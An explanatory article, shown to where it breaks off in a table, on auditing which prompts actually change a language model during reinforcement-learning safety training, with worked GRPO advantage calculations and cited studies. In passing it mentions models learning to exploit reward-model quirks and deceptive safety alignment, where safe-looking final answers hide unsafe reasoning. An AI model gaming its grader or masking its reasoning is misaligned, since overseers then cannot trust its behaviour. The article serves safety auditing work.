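# Auditing which prompts shaped a model during safety training

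## What does it mean for a prompt to shape a model?

Safety training is the stage when developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which safety training changes. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a large set of prompts, the answers are scored, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

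A list of the prompts used in safety training, with counts for topics such as weapons and self-harm, is easy to check but is weak evidence about the finished model. In reinforcement learning, the developers supply only the prompts, and the model writes the answers. What it learns from a prompt depends on how those answers score, so a prompt can be used dozens of times and barely change the weights. Auditing safety training means finding out which prompts did change the model, and that requires looking at what happens in a single training step.

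### One step of safety training

The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. At each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts. Suppose one of them asks for an email from a fake charity that collects people's bank details. The program samples several responses from the policy, called rollouts, and the rollouts for one prompt at one step form a group. Sampling is partly random, so out of eight rollouts, perhaps six are refusals and two are the requested email.

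A grader then gives every rollout a reward. The grader can be a learned reward model, a fixed rule or another AI system acting as judge. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety run that used a classifier that sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. In the simplest version, the reward was 1 if the classifier rated both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used a finer scale. For harmful requests, an AI judge graded the answer and the visible reasoning from 1 to 5, and the answer carried three quarters of the weight.

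Next the program calculates each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than some baseline. With the 0-or-1 reward and the group average of 0.75 as the baseline, the six refusals each scored 1 and have an advantage of 0.25, while the two fraudulent emails each scored 0 and have an advantage of −0.75. The program then adjusts the weights to make refusing this prompt more likely and writing the email less likely. Then it draws a new batch and starts again.

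In a large training run, each prompt contributes only a small part of any one update to the weights. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), for example, reports 256 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, so each update uses 4,096 rollouts. Safety prompts share the run with mathematics, code and puzzles.

### The policy gradient

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reduces the weight update to a direction multiplied by a score. If we treat a whole response as one action, the formula is:

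∇J(θ) = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here θ is the weights, and J(θ) is the average reward the policy earns with those weights, which training is meant to increase. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The prompt is x and the rollout is y. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces y in response to x, so ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the rollout more likely. A(x, y) is the rollout's advantage, and E is the average over sampled prompts and rollouts. The program moves the weights a small distance along the resulting gradient, and the learning rate sets that distance.

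The advantage is a multiplier on a rollout's effect on the weights. The update makes the rollout more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. When the advantage is zero, the rollout contributes nothing to the update, whatever its text contains. Most of what can go wrong with a safety prompt comes from rollouts with zero advantage.

### RLHF, PPO, GRPO and DPO

Modern safety training grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. First, people wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, people ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. Finally, the fine-tuned model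 answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored its answers.

For the last stage the team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO takes its baseline from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict how much reward to expect. A rollout that beats the prediction gets a positive advantage. When the prediction is wrong, even a group of rollouts with identical rewards pushes the policy. PPO also limits how far one batch can shift the policy by setting a rollout's gradient to zero once its probability has moved far enough in the wanted direction. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied PPO to safety with a very simple grader, a rule that checks for stock refusal phrases. The grader rewards refusals of harmful prompts and penalises refusals of benign ones. The paper reports a large improvement in fewer than 200 steps.

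Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model, typically a network about as large as the policy itself. The baseline is the average reward of the group. GRPO subtracts that average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

For the fake-charity prompt, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each refusal gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each fraudulent email about −1.73. This method takes little compute and works well, but it compares each rollout only with the others in its group. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every rollout therefore gets an advantage of zero whether the group is all safe or all unsafe.

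*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPO, which trains a model without reinforcement learning. It uses a fixed set of pairs, each with a prompt, an answer that people preferred and an answer that they rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, without sampling new answers or using a separate reward model. A pair has a strong effect when the model ranks its two answers the wrong way round and a weak one when the model already ranks them correctly, but the effect never quite reaches zero.

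*DeepSeekMath* fits all of these methods into one formula. They differ in where their answers and rewards come from, and in the multiplier applied to the gradient. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates written examples, the multiplier is always 1, so every example changes the weights, though less and less as the model learns to reproduce it. This is probably why people tend to assume that a model has learned from everything in its training set. That is a fair first guess for supervised fine-tuning but not for GRPO, where the multiplier can be zero for every rollout of a prompt, every time the prompt comes up.

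### Use, signal and influence

So the claim that a model "trained on" a prompt can mean three different things.

Saying that a prompt shaped a model can mean that the prompt was used in training: the program drew it, the model answered it and the grader scored the answers. This needs checking because developers often filter prompts before a run begins, so a prompt in the dataset they name may never enter the run. The Qwen team took harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and had the model answer each one eight times. They discarded every prompt whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, which left 13,700 training samples for the model's reasoning mode and 6,700 for its ordinary mode. The *Nemotron 3 Super* team removed prompts that an earlier version of the model consistently got right.

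It can also mean that the prompt produced a training signal, which is a gradient that comes from the reward. This excludes other forces on the weights. Many runs include a KL penalty, a term that holds the policy close to a frozen reference model, and that term acts whether or not the rewards differ. (Plenty of runs do without it. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a public library for this kind of training, leaves it off by default.)

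It can also mean that the prompt influenced the final model, so that some behaviour would be different if the prompt had been left out of training. The direct test is to retrain without the prompt and compare the two models. Doing this separately for thousands of prompts would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the answer from gradients, with tools such as influence functions.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A developer trains a model with GRPO, using eight rollouts per group, and draws each of three fraud prompts fifty times. A group is mixed if it contains both safe and unsafe rollouts. The developer then retrains the model three times, leaving out a different one of the three prompts each time, and measures how often each version refuses a separate set of fraud requests.

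| Prompt left out | Times drawn | Mixed groups | Refusals, original model | Refusals, retrained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged cheque | 50 | 0 | 94% | 94% |
| Fake invoice | 50 | 20 | 94% | 94% |
| Romance-scam script | 50 | 20 | 94% | 81% |

The model refused the forged-cheque prompt all 400 times. Every rollout earned a reward of 1, every group average was 1, and every advantage was zero. The model had learned to refuse such requests before this run began, perhaps during fine-tuning. In the training log the prompt looks like a triumph, with fifty visits and a perfect score each time, yet the grader's verdicts on it never moved a weight. (Its removal could still alter the run slightly, since other prompts would take its fifty places in the batches.)

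The fake-invoice prompt moved the weights in twenty separate steps, so it had signal. But it had almost no influence, because the training set held dozens of similar prompts that moved them in the same direction, and training worked just as well without it. The romance-scam prompt produced as many mixed groups, but nothing else in the set resembled it, and the model trained without it is noticeably worse.

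All three prompts would look the same in a table of what the developer trained on. A log of rewards and advantages would distinguish the forged cheque from the other two, but distinguishing the invoice from the romance scam requires the retraining or a good estimate of its result. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it, and people often present evidence for an easier claim as evidence for a harder one. A good test score doesn't show that a prompt shaped the model either, since this run is not the reason the model refuses forged cheques.

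### Risk categories

Thousands of prompts are too many to review one by one, so developers label them by risk category, a class of harm such as fraud, weapons or self-harm. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a scheme called CatQA, which has eleven categories with five subcategories each. Its "fraud and deception" category covers identity theft, phishing, false advertising, scamming and counterfeiting.

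Category labels have several uses. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model that screens text for harmful content, uses them to balance its training data and to test the model by category. It lists 3,742 training rows for self-harm and 1,630 for financial crime. In the fine-tuning data for *Nemotron 3 Super*, a prompt's category helps determine what a good answer looks like. Someone at risk of self-harm, for example, should get helpline details rather than a bare refusal. Regulation is another reason to label prompts. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, takes some of its eleven categories from the systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

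The boundaries between categories are chosen, and they vary widely. CatQA puts phishing under fraud and deception but financial fraud under economic harm. *BELLS-O* counts scams and phishing as harmful manipulation, and financial crimes as illegal activities. The Qwen3Guard policy has no fraud category. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), more than half of the safety-related prompts fall into one category, "Illicit". A category that broad could show plenty of training signal even if the fraud prompts in it produced none, so the choice of labels partly determines which gaps an audit can find.

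Row counts by category are also counts of available prompts. A count of 1,630 for financial crime shows that a developer thought about the topic and gathered that many examples. If those examples had been prompts in a GRPO run, we couldn't tell from the count whether any of them produced a gradient.

An audit of safety training therefore has to identify both the prompts that changed the model and the risk categories that had no effect on it. Prompts that changed the model leave nonzero advantages and changed weights, and an auditor can work back from those. A category that had no effect leaves no such trace, so the auditor can find it only by recording every category from the start. The record also has to include the model's answers, because they help explain why a category had no effect. The model may already refuse every request in the category, as with the forged cheque, and then little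 is lost. But Latif and colleagues warn that difficult prompts might draw unsafe answers every time, and the model would then keep helping with the fraud because it would have no contrast between safe and unsafe answers to learn from.

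## When does a safety prompt teach the model nothing?

In GRPO, a prompt adds nothing to an update when all of its rollouts earn the same reward, because the advantage formula subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, which leaves zero. The forged-cheque prompt added nothing because the model refused it all 400 times, and the result would have been the same if the model had forged the cheque all 400 times.

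### Equal rewards

Suppose the grader gives 1 for a safe rollout and 0 for an unsafe one. GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the rollouts are all safe or all unsafe, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage is 0/0. That is undefined, but standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCOPE-RL*. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use a version that adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantage zero.

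A group whose rewards are all equal is called a zero-variance group. Every advantage in it is zero, so its rewards contribute nothing to the update. *ExTra* (2026) proves that this also holds for the clipped objective that GRPO uses in practice, which limits each update as PPO does. For such a group, the reward part of the objective is zero whatever the weights are, so only a separate term such as the KL penalty can still produce an update from the prompt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on maths problems that a small model always solved or always failed across 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

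A harsher penalty doesn't help when all eight answers in a group are unsafe, because GRPO compares each fraudulent email only with the other answers in its group. If the grader gives −10 for an unsafe answer instead of 0, the eight rewards and their mean are all −10, so every advantage is still zero.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, doesn't help either. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages are the same, up to a constant factor, as those of RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. With either method, if every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the subtraction still makes every advantage zero. DAPO, another variant, discards zero-variance groups and samples replacements to keep the batch full of useful groups, but the model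 learns nothing from the discarded prompts.

### The chance of a mixed group

How often a prompt gives a useful group depends on its safe-response rate, p, which is the probability that the policy answers it safely. If the program samples the G rollouts of a group independently, the chance that all G are safe is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G. The chance that all G are unsafe is (1 − p)^G. Every other group is mixed, so:

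P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With groups of eight, the formula gives:

| Safe-response rate p | All unsafe | Mixed | All safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.8% | ≈ 0% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 7.7% | ≈ 0% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 33.7% | ≈ 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | ≈ 0% | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.99 | ≈ 0% | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| 0.999 | ≈ 0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

When the model refuses a prompt half the time, about 99% of visits to that prompt produce a mixed group, with both safe and unsafe responses. This falls to 34% when the model responds safely 5% of the time, and to 8% when it does so 1% of the time. So training corrects the model least often on the harmful requests it handles worst.

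Using groups of 64 rollouts instead of eight raises the chance of a mixed group to 96% at p = 0.05 and to 47% at p = 0.01, but it requires eight times as much sampling. If p is exactly 0 or 1, no group size produces a mixed group.

The formula matches real data well, at least in mathematics. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 problems that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The formula predicts from the success rates that 44% of groups of eight attempts will be all correct or all wrong. When they drew such groups from the recorded attempts, the figure was 43%. The formula doesn't depend on the subject, so it should work equally well for safe and unsafe answers.

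A run may visit each prompt many times. Over fifty visits of eight rollouts each, a prompt whose rollouts are safe with probability p = 0.01 gets 400 rollouts, and the chance that all of them are unsafe is about 2%. For p = 0.001, the chance is 67%. These figures assume that p stays constant, but in a real run, updates from other prompts would shift it. One zero-variance group is therefore weak evidence of whether the prompt will produce a signal later.

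*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the steps on which each prompt gave a nonzero update, in runs on tasks with checkable answers, again with groups of eight. Hard prompts, on which the model improved slowly, averaged 2.14 such steps per run, against 5.26 for easy prompts. Each of the 156 prompts analyzed gave an update in at least one of the five runs. But the model still improved slowly on 35 prompts that had at least as many of these steps as the average learnable prompt, so groups with mixed rewards are necessary for learning in GRPO but don't guarantee it.

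### One safe rollout in eight

Suppose a reworded version of the fake-charity request draws one refusal and seven fraudulent emails. The mean reward is 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The advantages are:

- for the refusal, (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65
- for each email, (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

The lone refusal gets a push seven times as strong as the push on any one email, and the eight advantages add up to zero. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

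The size of the whole update is less lopsided. Bay and Yearick prove that if k of the G rollouts earn the reward, GRPO's update for the group is exactly:

√(k(G − k)) / G × (average direction of the safe rollouts − average direction of the unsafe ones)

A rollout's direction is the change in the weights that makes that rollout more likely. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for one safe rollout in eight, so a single safe rollout gives about two thirds of the largest possible factor. Prompts with a low p therefore lose most of their signal in groups with no safe rollout, and comparatively little in groups with only one.

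Depending on a single answer is risky because it may have earned its reward by accident. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained a model on one maths problem at a time. Some problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts improved its scores on other problems, but many made those scores sharply worse, sometimes worse than before training. In one case the model had stated the right number for a geometry problem with no reasoning, and the reward reinforced the shortcut. A safety run could go wrong in a similar way if the one "safe" rollout was a fraudulent email that broke off before it asked for the bank details. The update would then reinforce breaking off emails instead of refusing to write them.

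### All safe or all unsafe

The formula for a mixed group doesn't change if we swap p and 1 − p, so the table above reads the same from bottom to top if we also swap the safe and unsafe columns. GRPO's advantages are therefore the same for eight refusals as for eight fraudulent emails, although the difference matters greatly for the safety of the finished model.

When a group is all safe, as with the forged cheque, the missing signal does little harm. But eight refusals don't prove the model is safe on that prompt. A model that writes the fraudulent email 5% of the time still produces an all-safe group 66% of the times the prompt is used, and a 5% failure rate is high for a model with millions of users.

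An all-safe prompt can also be worth keeping in the run. If updates from other prompts weaken the model's refusals, unsafe rollouts start to appear, and training on the now mixed group reinforces refusal. Before a run begins, some developers filter out the prompts that the model always refuses, and so lose this protection.

When a group is all unsafe, the model has helped with the fraud eight times and the grader has scored it zero eight times. The model never produced the refusal that training was supposed to reinforce, so the reward did not change it. Neither the prompt list nor a check of the grader would reveal a problem, because the developers included the prompt and the grader judged every answer correctly. About half of the groups in a preliminary safety run by Chen and colleagues were entirely unsafe.

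Benign prompts can have the same problem. Developers include them so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything, and the grader rewards helpful answers to them. If the model refuses a harmless question about cheque fraud in all eight rollouts, the rewards are again equal, so the model keeps refusing.

The usual training charts don't show this. He et al. note that loss curves and accuracy look stable while the updates lose their effect. A log of advantages would show that a prompt gave no signal, but not why. To find out why, an auditor needs the group's mean reward, which is 1 when every answer was safe and 0 when every answer was unsafe.

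The auditor also needs the mean reward for each prompt. Suppose a category has ten fraud prompts, five that the model always refuses and five that it always helps with. None of the ten ever gives a mixed group, and half of them show a serious failure that the run will never fix. Yet the category's average reward is 0.5, the same as in the ideal case in the table above.

### Why PPO and Adam don't solve it

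We might suspect that the trouble lies in comparing rollouts only within a group, and that PPO, with its separate value model, would escape it. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the problem is more general. Let V(x; θ) be the average reward that a policy with weights θ earns on prompt x, with all rewards between −1 and 1. Then:

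‖∇V(x; θ)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ(x; θ) · STD(x; θ)^(2/3)

The left side is the length of the expected gradient, which is the average gradient over all the answers the policy might give. On the right, L is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ measures how strongly a change in the weights can alter the model's scores for the next token. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over all possible answers, weighted by their probability. As it approaches zero, the expected gradient must too. The average reward is not on the right side, so the result holds both for prompts the model nearly always refuses and for prompts it nearly always helps with.

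The proof relies on the probabilities of all possible answers adding up to one, which means a language model can't make every answer more likely at once. If every answer earned the same reward, the training updates from the different answers, weighted by the answers' probabilities, would cancel exactly.

Real rewards vary a little, so the proof uses a threshold c to separate answers with rewards within c of the average from those further away. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the total probability of the distant answers to STD²/c², so they are too rare to contribute much. The nearby answers all have almost the same reward, so their pushes almost cancel, leaving a remainder at most proportional to c. Lowering c improves the cancellation but puts more answers in the distant set. Setting c to STD^(2/3) balances the two errors and gives the bound.

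For PPO, Razin and colleagues show that the expected gradient can differ from ∇V only to the extent that the policy has moved since PPO last sampled from it. At the start of each round it hasn't moved, so the same bound applies. A wrong prediction from PPO's value model can give answers with equal rewards a nonzero advantage, and these answers do move the weights. But if the value model is wrong by the same amount for every answer to the prompt, the updates cancel on average, again because the probabilities add up to one, so they add noise to the run without moving the model towards refusal.

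The optimizer, which turns gradients into changes in the weights, doesn't make up for a prompt's tiny gradient. Adam, the usual choice, enlarges its steps when gradients are small, but it works on the gradient of the whole batch. If one fraud prompt contributes almost nothing to that gradient, it still contributes almost nothing after rescaling, and the prompts with more varied rewards still determine how the weights change. A higher learning rate fails for the same reason. When Razin and colleagues raised the learning rate by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 on NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the average training reward fell from 0.101 to between 0.012 and 0.053.

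These results only give upper bounds. L and γ can be large, so we can't tell from them how small a real gradient will be, and we need experiments to show that the effect matters. Razin and colleagues ran PPO with Adam on seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, many prompts began with a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. On NarrativeQA, prompts with more initial spread tended to have larger reward changes after reinforcement learning (correlation 0.48), but there was almost no such relationship after supervised fine-tuning (0.05).

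Those prompts might instead have failed because the program sampled too few answers to find a good one. To rule this out, the team used classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the exact gradient. They first trained models to spread their guesses over several labels for each example, then, for some examples, rewarded only a label outside the usual guesses. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning couldn't reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning did so quickly.

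That set-up is close to the hard case in safety training, where a model has to replace a habitual answer with one it almost never gives. The text models in these experiments were small (GPT-2 and T5-base) and none of the tasks involved safety, so the figures may not carry over, but the theorem doesn't depend on model size or task.

The team also worked out how long learning takes in a simplified linear model. Reinforcement learning time grows at least as fast as 1/STD², while supervised fine-tuning time grows no faster than log(1/STD). If the initial STD were ten times smaller, reinforcement learning would therefore take about a hundred times longer, but supervised fine-tuning would need only a fixed amount of extra time.

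### How the signal fades

The theorem of Razin and colleagues doesn't quite settle the question for GRPO. A small reward standard deviation shrinks the gradient, but GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which could in principle cancel the shrinkage.

It doesn't cancel it when the reward is 0 or 1, as Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show for maths problems. For a prompt with success rate p, the length of GRPO's gradient is √(p(1 − p)) multiplied by the length of the difference between the average directions of the right and wrong answers. If no single token contributes a gradient longer than B, and an answer has at most T tokens, neither average can be longer than BT, and so:

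‖gradient‖ ≤ 2BT · √(p(1 − p))

The factor √(p(1 − p)) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. It falls to 0.22 at p = 0.05 and 0.10 at p = 0.01, and is symmetric, so it has the same values at 0.95 and 0.99. Without GRPO's division, the factor would be p(1 − p), which falls much faster, from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.01. The division therefore strengthens the signal from hard prompts, but that signal still vanishes as p approaches 0. Mahrooghi and colleagues offer the analysis as simplified intuition, not a full theory of training, partly because the gap between right and wrong answers also varies from prompt to prompt.

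Their calculation uses the true mean and standard deviation of the rewards, which in effect assumes a very large group. In a group of eight, GRPO has to estimate both from the sample, and all eight responses to a hard prompt often get the same reward. Bay and Yearick give the exact average gradient for any group size. With eight rollouts, a prompt at p = 0.05 gets only 54% of the gradient it would get from a very large group, while a prompt at p = 0.5 gets 93%.

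If safe and unsafe answers differ equally strongly for every prompt, the two effects together mean that a visit to a prompt at p = 0.05 moves the weights, on average, about a quarter as far as a visit to one at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, a visit moves them about one eighteenth as far. So a developer who draws every fraud prompt fifty times has not trained on them equally. Prompts near the middle account for most of the change in the weights, and the prompts the model fails most often contribute very little until something else raises their safe-response rate.

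If the policy never gives a safe answer to a prompt, repeating that prompt in training can't help. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO and several related algorithms all try to raise some increasing function of p, the probability of a correct answer. For GRPO, that function is approximately the arcsine of √p. No version of the policy gradient makes progress unless the model or its developers can produce a correct answer. In safety training the developers usually can, since writing a refusal is easy. But GRPO learns only from answers that the policy samples, so a refusal the developers write has to enter the training some other way.

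## When do rewards and gradients give a false picture?

The simplest audit of a GRPO run counts the zero-variance groups in each risk category. If the grader gives only 0 or 1 and never makes a mistake, this count finds every group whose rewards taught the model nothing. Real graders make mistakes, and many give finer scores. A category can therefore seem to have plenty of training signal when the model learned nothing about safety from it, or seem to have none when the model's answers varied a great deal. The training objective may also include terms other than the reward, and PPO and DPO each hide missing signal differently.

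### Scores that differ in the third decimal

A learned reward model gives scores such as 0.9127, and two different answers almost never get exactly the same one. Suppose the policy refuses the fake-charity request eight times in slightly different words, and the reward model scores the refusals like this:

| Number of refusals | Score | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.911 | −0.002 | −1.63 |
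| 2 | 0.912 | −0.001 | −0.82 |
| 2 | 0.913 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.914 | +0.001 | +0.82 |
| 1 | 0.915 | +0.002 | +1.63 |

The standard deviation is only 0.0012, and dividing by it turns differences of a thousandth into full-size advantages. A 0-or-1 grader would give each refusal an advantage of +1 in a group with four refusals and four fraudulent emails. The refusal that scored 0.915 here gets a larger advantage than that, and the reason may be only a difference in punctuation.

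GRPO can turn even tiny differences in reward into large advantages. It divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the squared advantages average exactly 1. At least one advantage must therefore be 1 or more in size, however small the differences between rewards. (In programs that use G − 1 instead of the group size G to calculate the standard deviation, the minimum for eight rollouts is 0.94.) The effect is strongest in groups of two, where normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.9 or by 0.0009.

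The only protection is the tiny constant, ε, that many programs add to the denominator. With it, the typical (root-mean-square) size of an advantage is:

standard deviation / (standard deviation + ε)

If ε is 0.0001, this comes to 0.92 for the eight refusals, so the constant barely matters. If the scores differed in the fifth decimal instead of the third, the result would be 0.11. The constant therefore suppresses noise only when the spread of the scores is about as small as ε.

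Counting zero-variance groups doesn't detect any of this. Hugging Face's trainer logs the fraction of samples whose group has a reward standard deviation of zero, but with a learned reward model, that fraction will stay close to zero even if the policy answers each prompt the same way every time. Setting a threshold on the advantages hardly helps either. Chen and colleagues count an all-unsafe group as collapsed if every advantage in it is smaller than 0.05. With continuous scores, that can happen only if the standard deviation is below about ε/19.

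The eight answers could equally be fraudulent emails with scores around 0.03. GRPO would then make the highest-scoring email more likely, at full strength. With a 0-or-1 grader, this group would not have changed the model, so the finer scores do harm here.

Small differences between scores can be real, since one refusal may be slightly better than another. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise, so the group's variance is roughly the variance of the true values plus that of the noise. When the answers are about equally good, nearly all of the variance is noise, and GRPO scales it up to the same size as a real difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly proves that if a prompt's reward variance falls to a hundredth of its value and nothing else changes, the lower bound on the squared error of its normalized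 gradient rises a hundredfold. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls these scaled-up differences "illusory advantage" and blames them for models that learn to exploit the reward model's quirks.

One way to find fragile advantages is to estimate how far the reward model's weights would have to move before an advantage changed sign. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives an approximate formula for this distance in GRPO, which is the size of the advantage divided by the length of its gradient with respect to those weights. If a slightly different reward model would have reversed the advantage's sign, the advantage is weak evidence about safety.

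Rewards can also differ for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), the model can look up safety rules with a tool. A safe answer to a harmful prompt earns 1.5, an unsafe one earns 0, and each faulty tool call subtracts 0.4. Suppose the model gives eight safe answers to a prompt about fraud, and one of them contains a faulty call. Seven answers earn 1.5 and one earns 1.1, so the advantages are +0.38 for the seven and −2.65 for the eighth, the same as if the eighth answer had been unsafe. The log shows a strong signal from the fraud prompt, even though the rewards differed only because of the tool call. An auditor can avoid this mistake by labelling each rollout safe or unsafe independently of its reward, then counting the groups that contain both labels.

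### Switching the scaling off

Developers can leave out the division, which takes one setting in Hugging Face's trainer. The largest advantage in the table then falls from 1.63 to 0.002. The documentation warns that without the division, the size of the updates depends directly on the raw reward scale and on which prompts are in the batch. If a developer replaces a grader that scores from 0 to 1 with one that scores from 0 to 10, the advantages become ten times as large.

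Whether dropping the division improves the model appears to depend on the grader. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended tasks with a learned reward model. Dropping the division raised its win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness judged by another model. With right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics, where the grader adds no noise, dropping it made little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little difference for a model of about a billion parameters on school maths problems. Dropping both the division and a correction for answer length changed accuracy by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, about as much as changing the random seed.

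Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, did find that removing the usual division can hurt training. After 300 steps on school maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the division was ahead of one trained without it by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. They argue that the division in effect gives each prompt its own step size. They prove, in a simplified model, that where a prompt's rewards vary little, the average reward also curves little as the weights change, so training can safely take a larger step. The lead disappeared in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already solved most of its training set, probably because few prompts still gave any signal and those few were alike. All the rewards were 0 or 1, so the experiments measure the division's benefit when there is no grader noise for it to amplify.

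In safety training, removing the division would mainly hurt learning on prompts that the model rarely answers safely, because their signal fades much faster without it. Developers who remove it to reduce a grader's noise also weaken the signal from the rare refusals that the model most needs to learn from.

One compromise, available in Hugging Face's trainer, is to subtract the mean of the group but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that standard deviation is 0.3, the largest advantage in the table becomes 0.007, while real differences between safe and unsafe answers keep a reasonable size. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, though, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with batch-wide scaling than with the usual scaling. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone apps, sets a lower limit on the divisor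 instead and reports fewer spikes in the gradient. With a lower limit of 0.05, the largest advantage in the table would be 0.04.

A 0-or-1 reward mostly avoids this problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, calculates that for groups of eight answers with such rewards, the division changes the relative strength of two mixed groups by at most a factor of 1.51. If the reward is instead the share of 40 people who chose an item, the division can give one person's vote the same weight as a unanimous vote, though the paper treats this as a worst case. One training run with vote-share rewards diverged, but another trained normally once the researchers controlled for length. A safety grader that averaged the votes of 40 judges would run the same risk.

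### Different answers with the same reward

Coarse rewards have the opposite weakness, because GRPO receives only the scores and can't learn from any difference they leave out. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the point that, with any single-number reward, an answer's advantage within its group rises with its score and depends on nothing else. If the grader gives two very different answers in a group the same score, they get the same advantage. If it gives every answer in the group the same score, the log shows a zero-variance group.

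A grader that looks for stock refusal phrases, like the rule in *AlphaAlign*, may count any answer containing one as a refusal, even if the answer apologises and then writes the requested fraudulent email "for educational purposes". A group that mixes such answers with real refusals would then look all safe.

Graders that read only the final answer can miss differences in the reasoning before it. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with several different rewards. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the safety score for final answers rose from 87.9 to 99.4, but a score for recognising the harm during reasoning rose only from 52.4 to 57.8. Rewarding early recognition of the harm raised the recognition score to 71.6, but the final-answer score was lower, at 93.3. If a model's final answers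 are safe 99.4% of the time, at least 95% of groups of eight answers are all safe, so grading final answers provides almost no further training signal. When asked to write a scam email, the model may still reason in different ways, from recognising the scam at once to planning the email and refusing at the last moment.

An auditor can rescore saved rollouts from zero-variance groups with a second grader to check whether the model behaved uniformly or the first grader failed to detect differences. The second grader should work differently from the first, for example by reading the reasoning as well as the answer, or by using a different underlying model. It should also give a safe-or-unsafe verdict, because continuous scores would differ within every group.

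| Second grader's verdicts on the group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same as the first grader's on every answer | The behaviour really was uniform |
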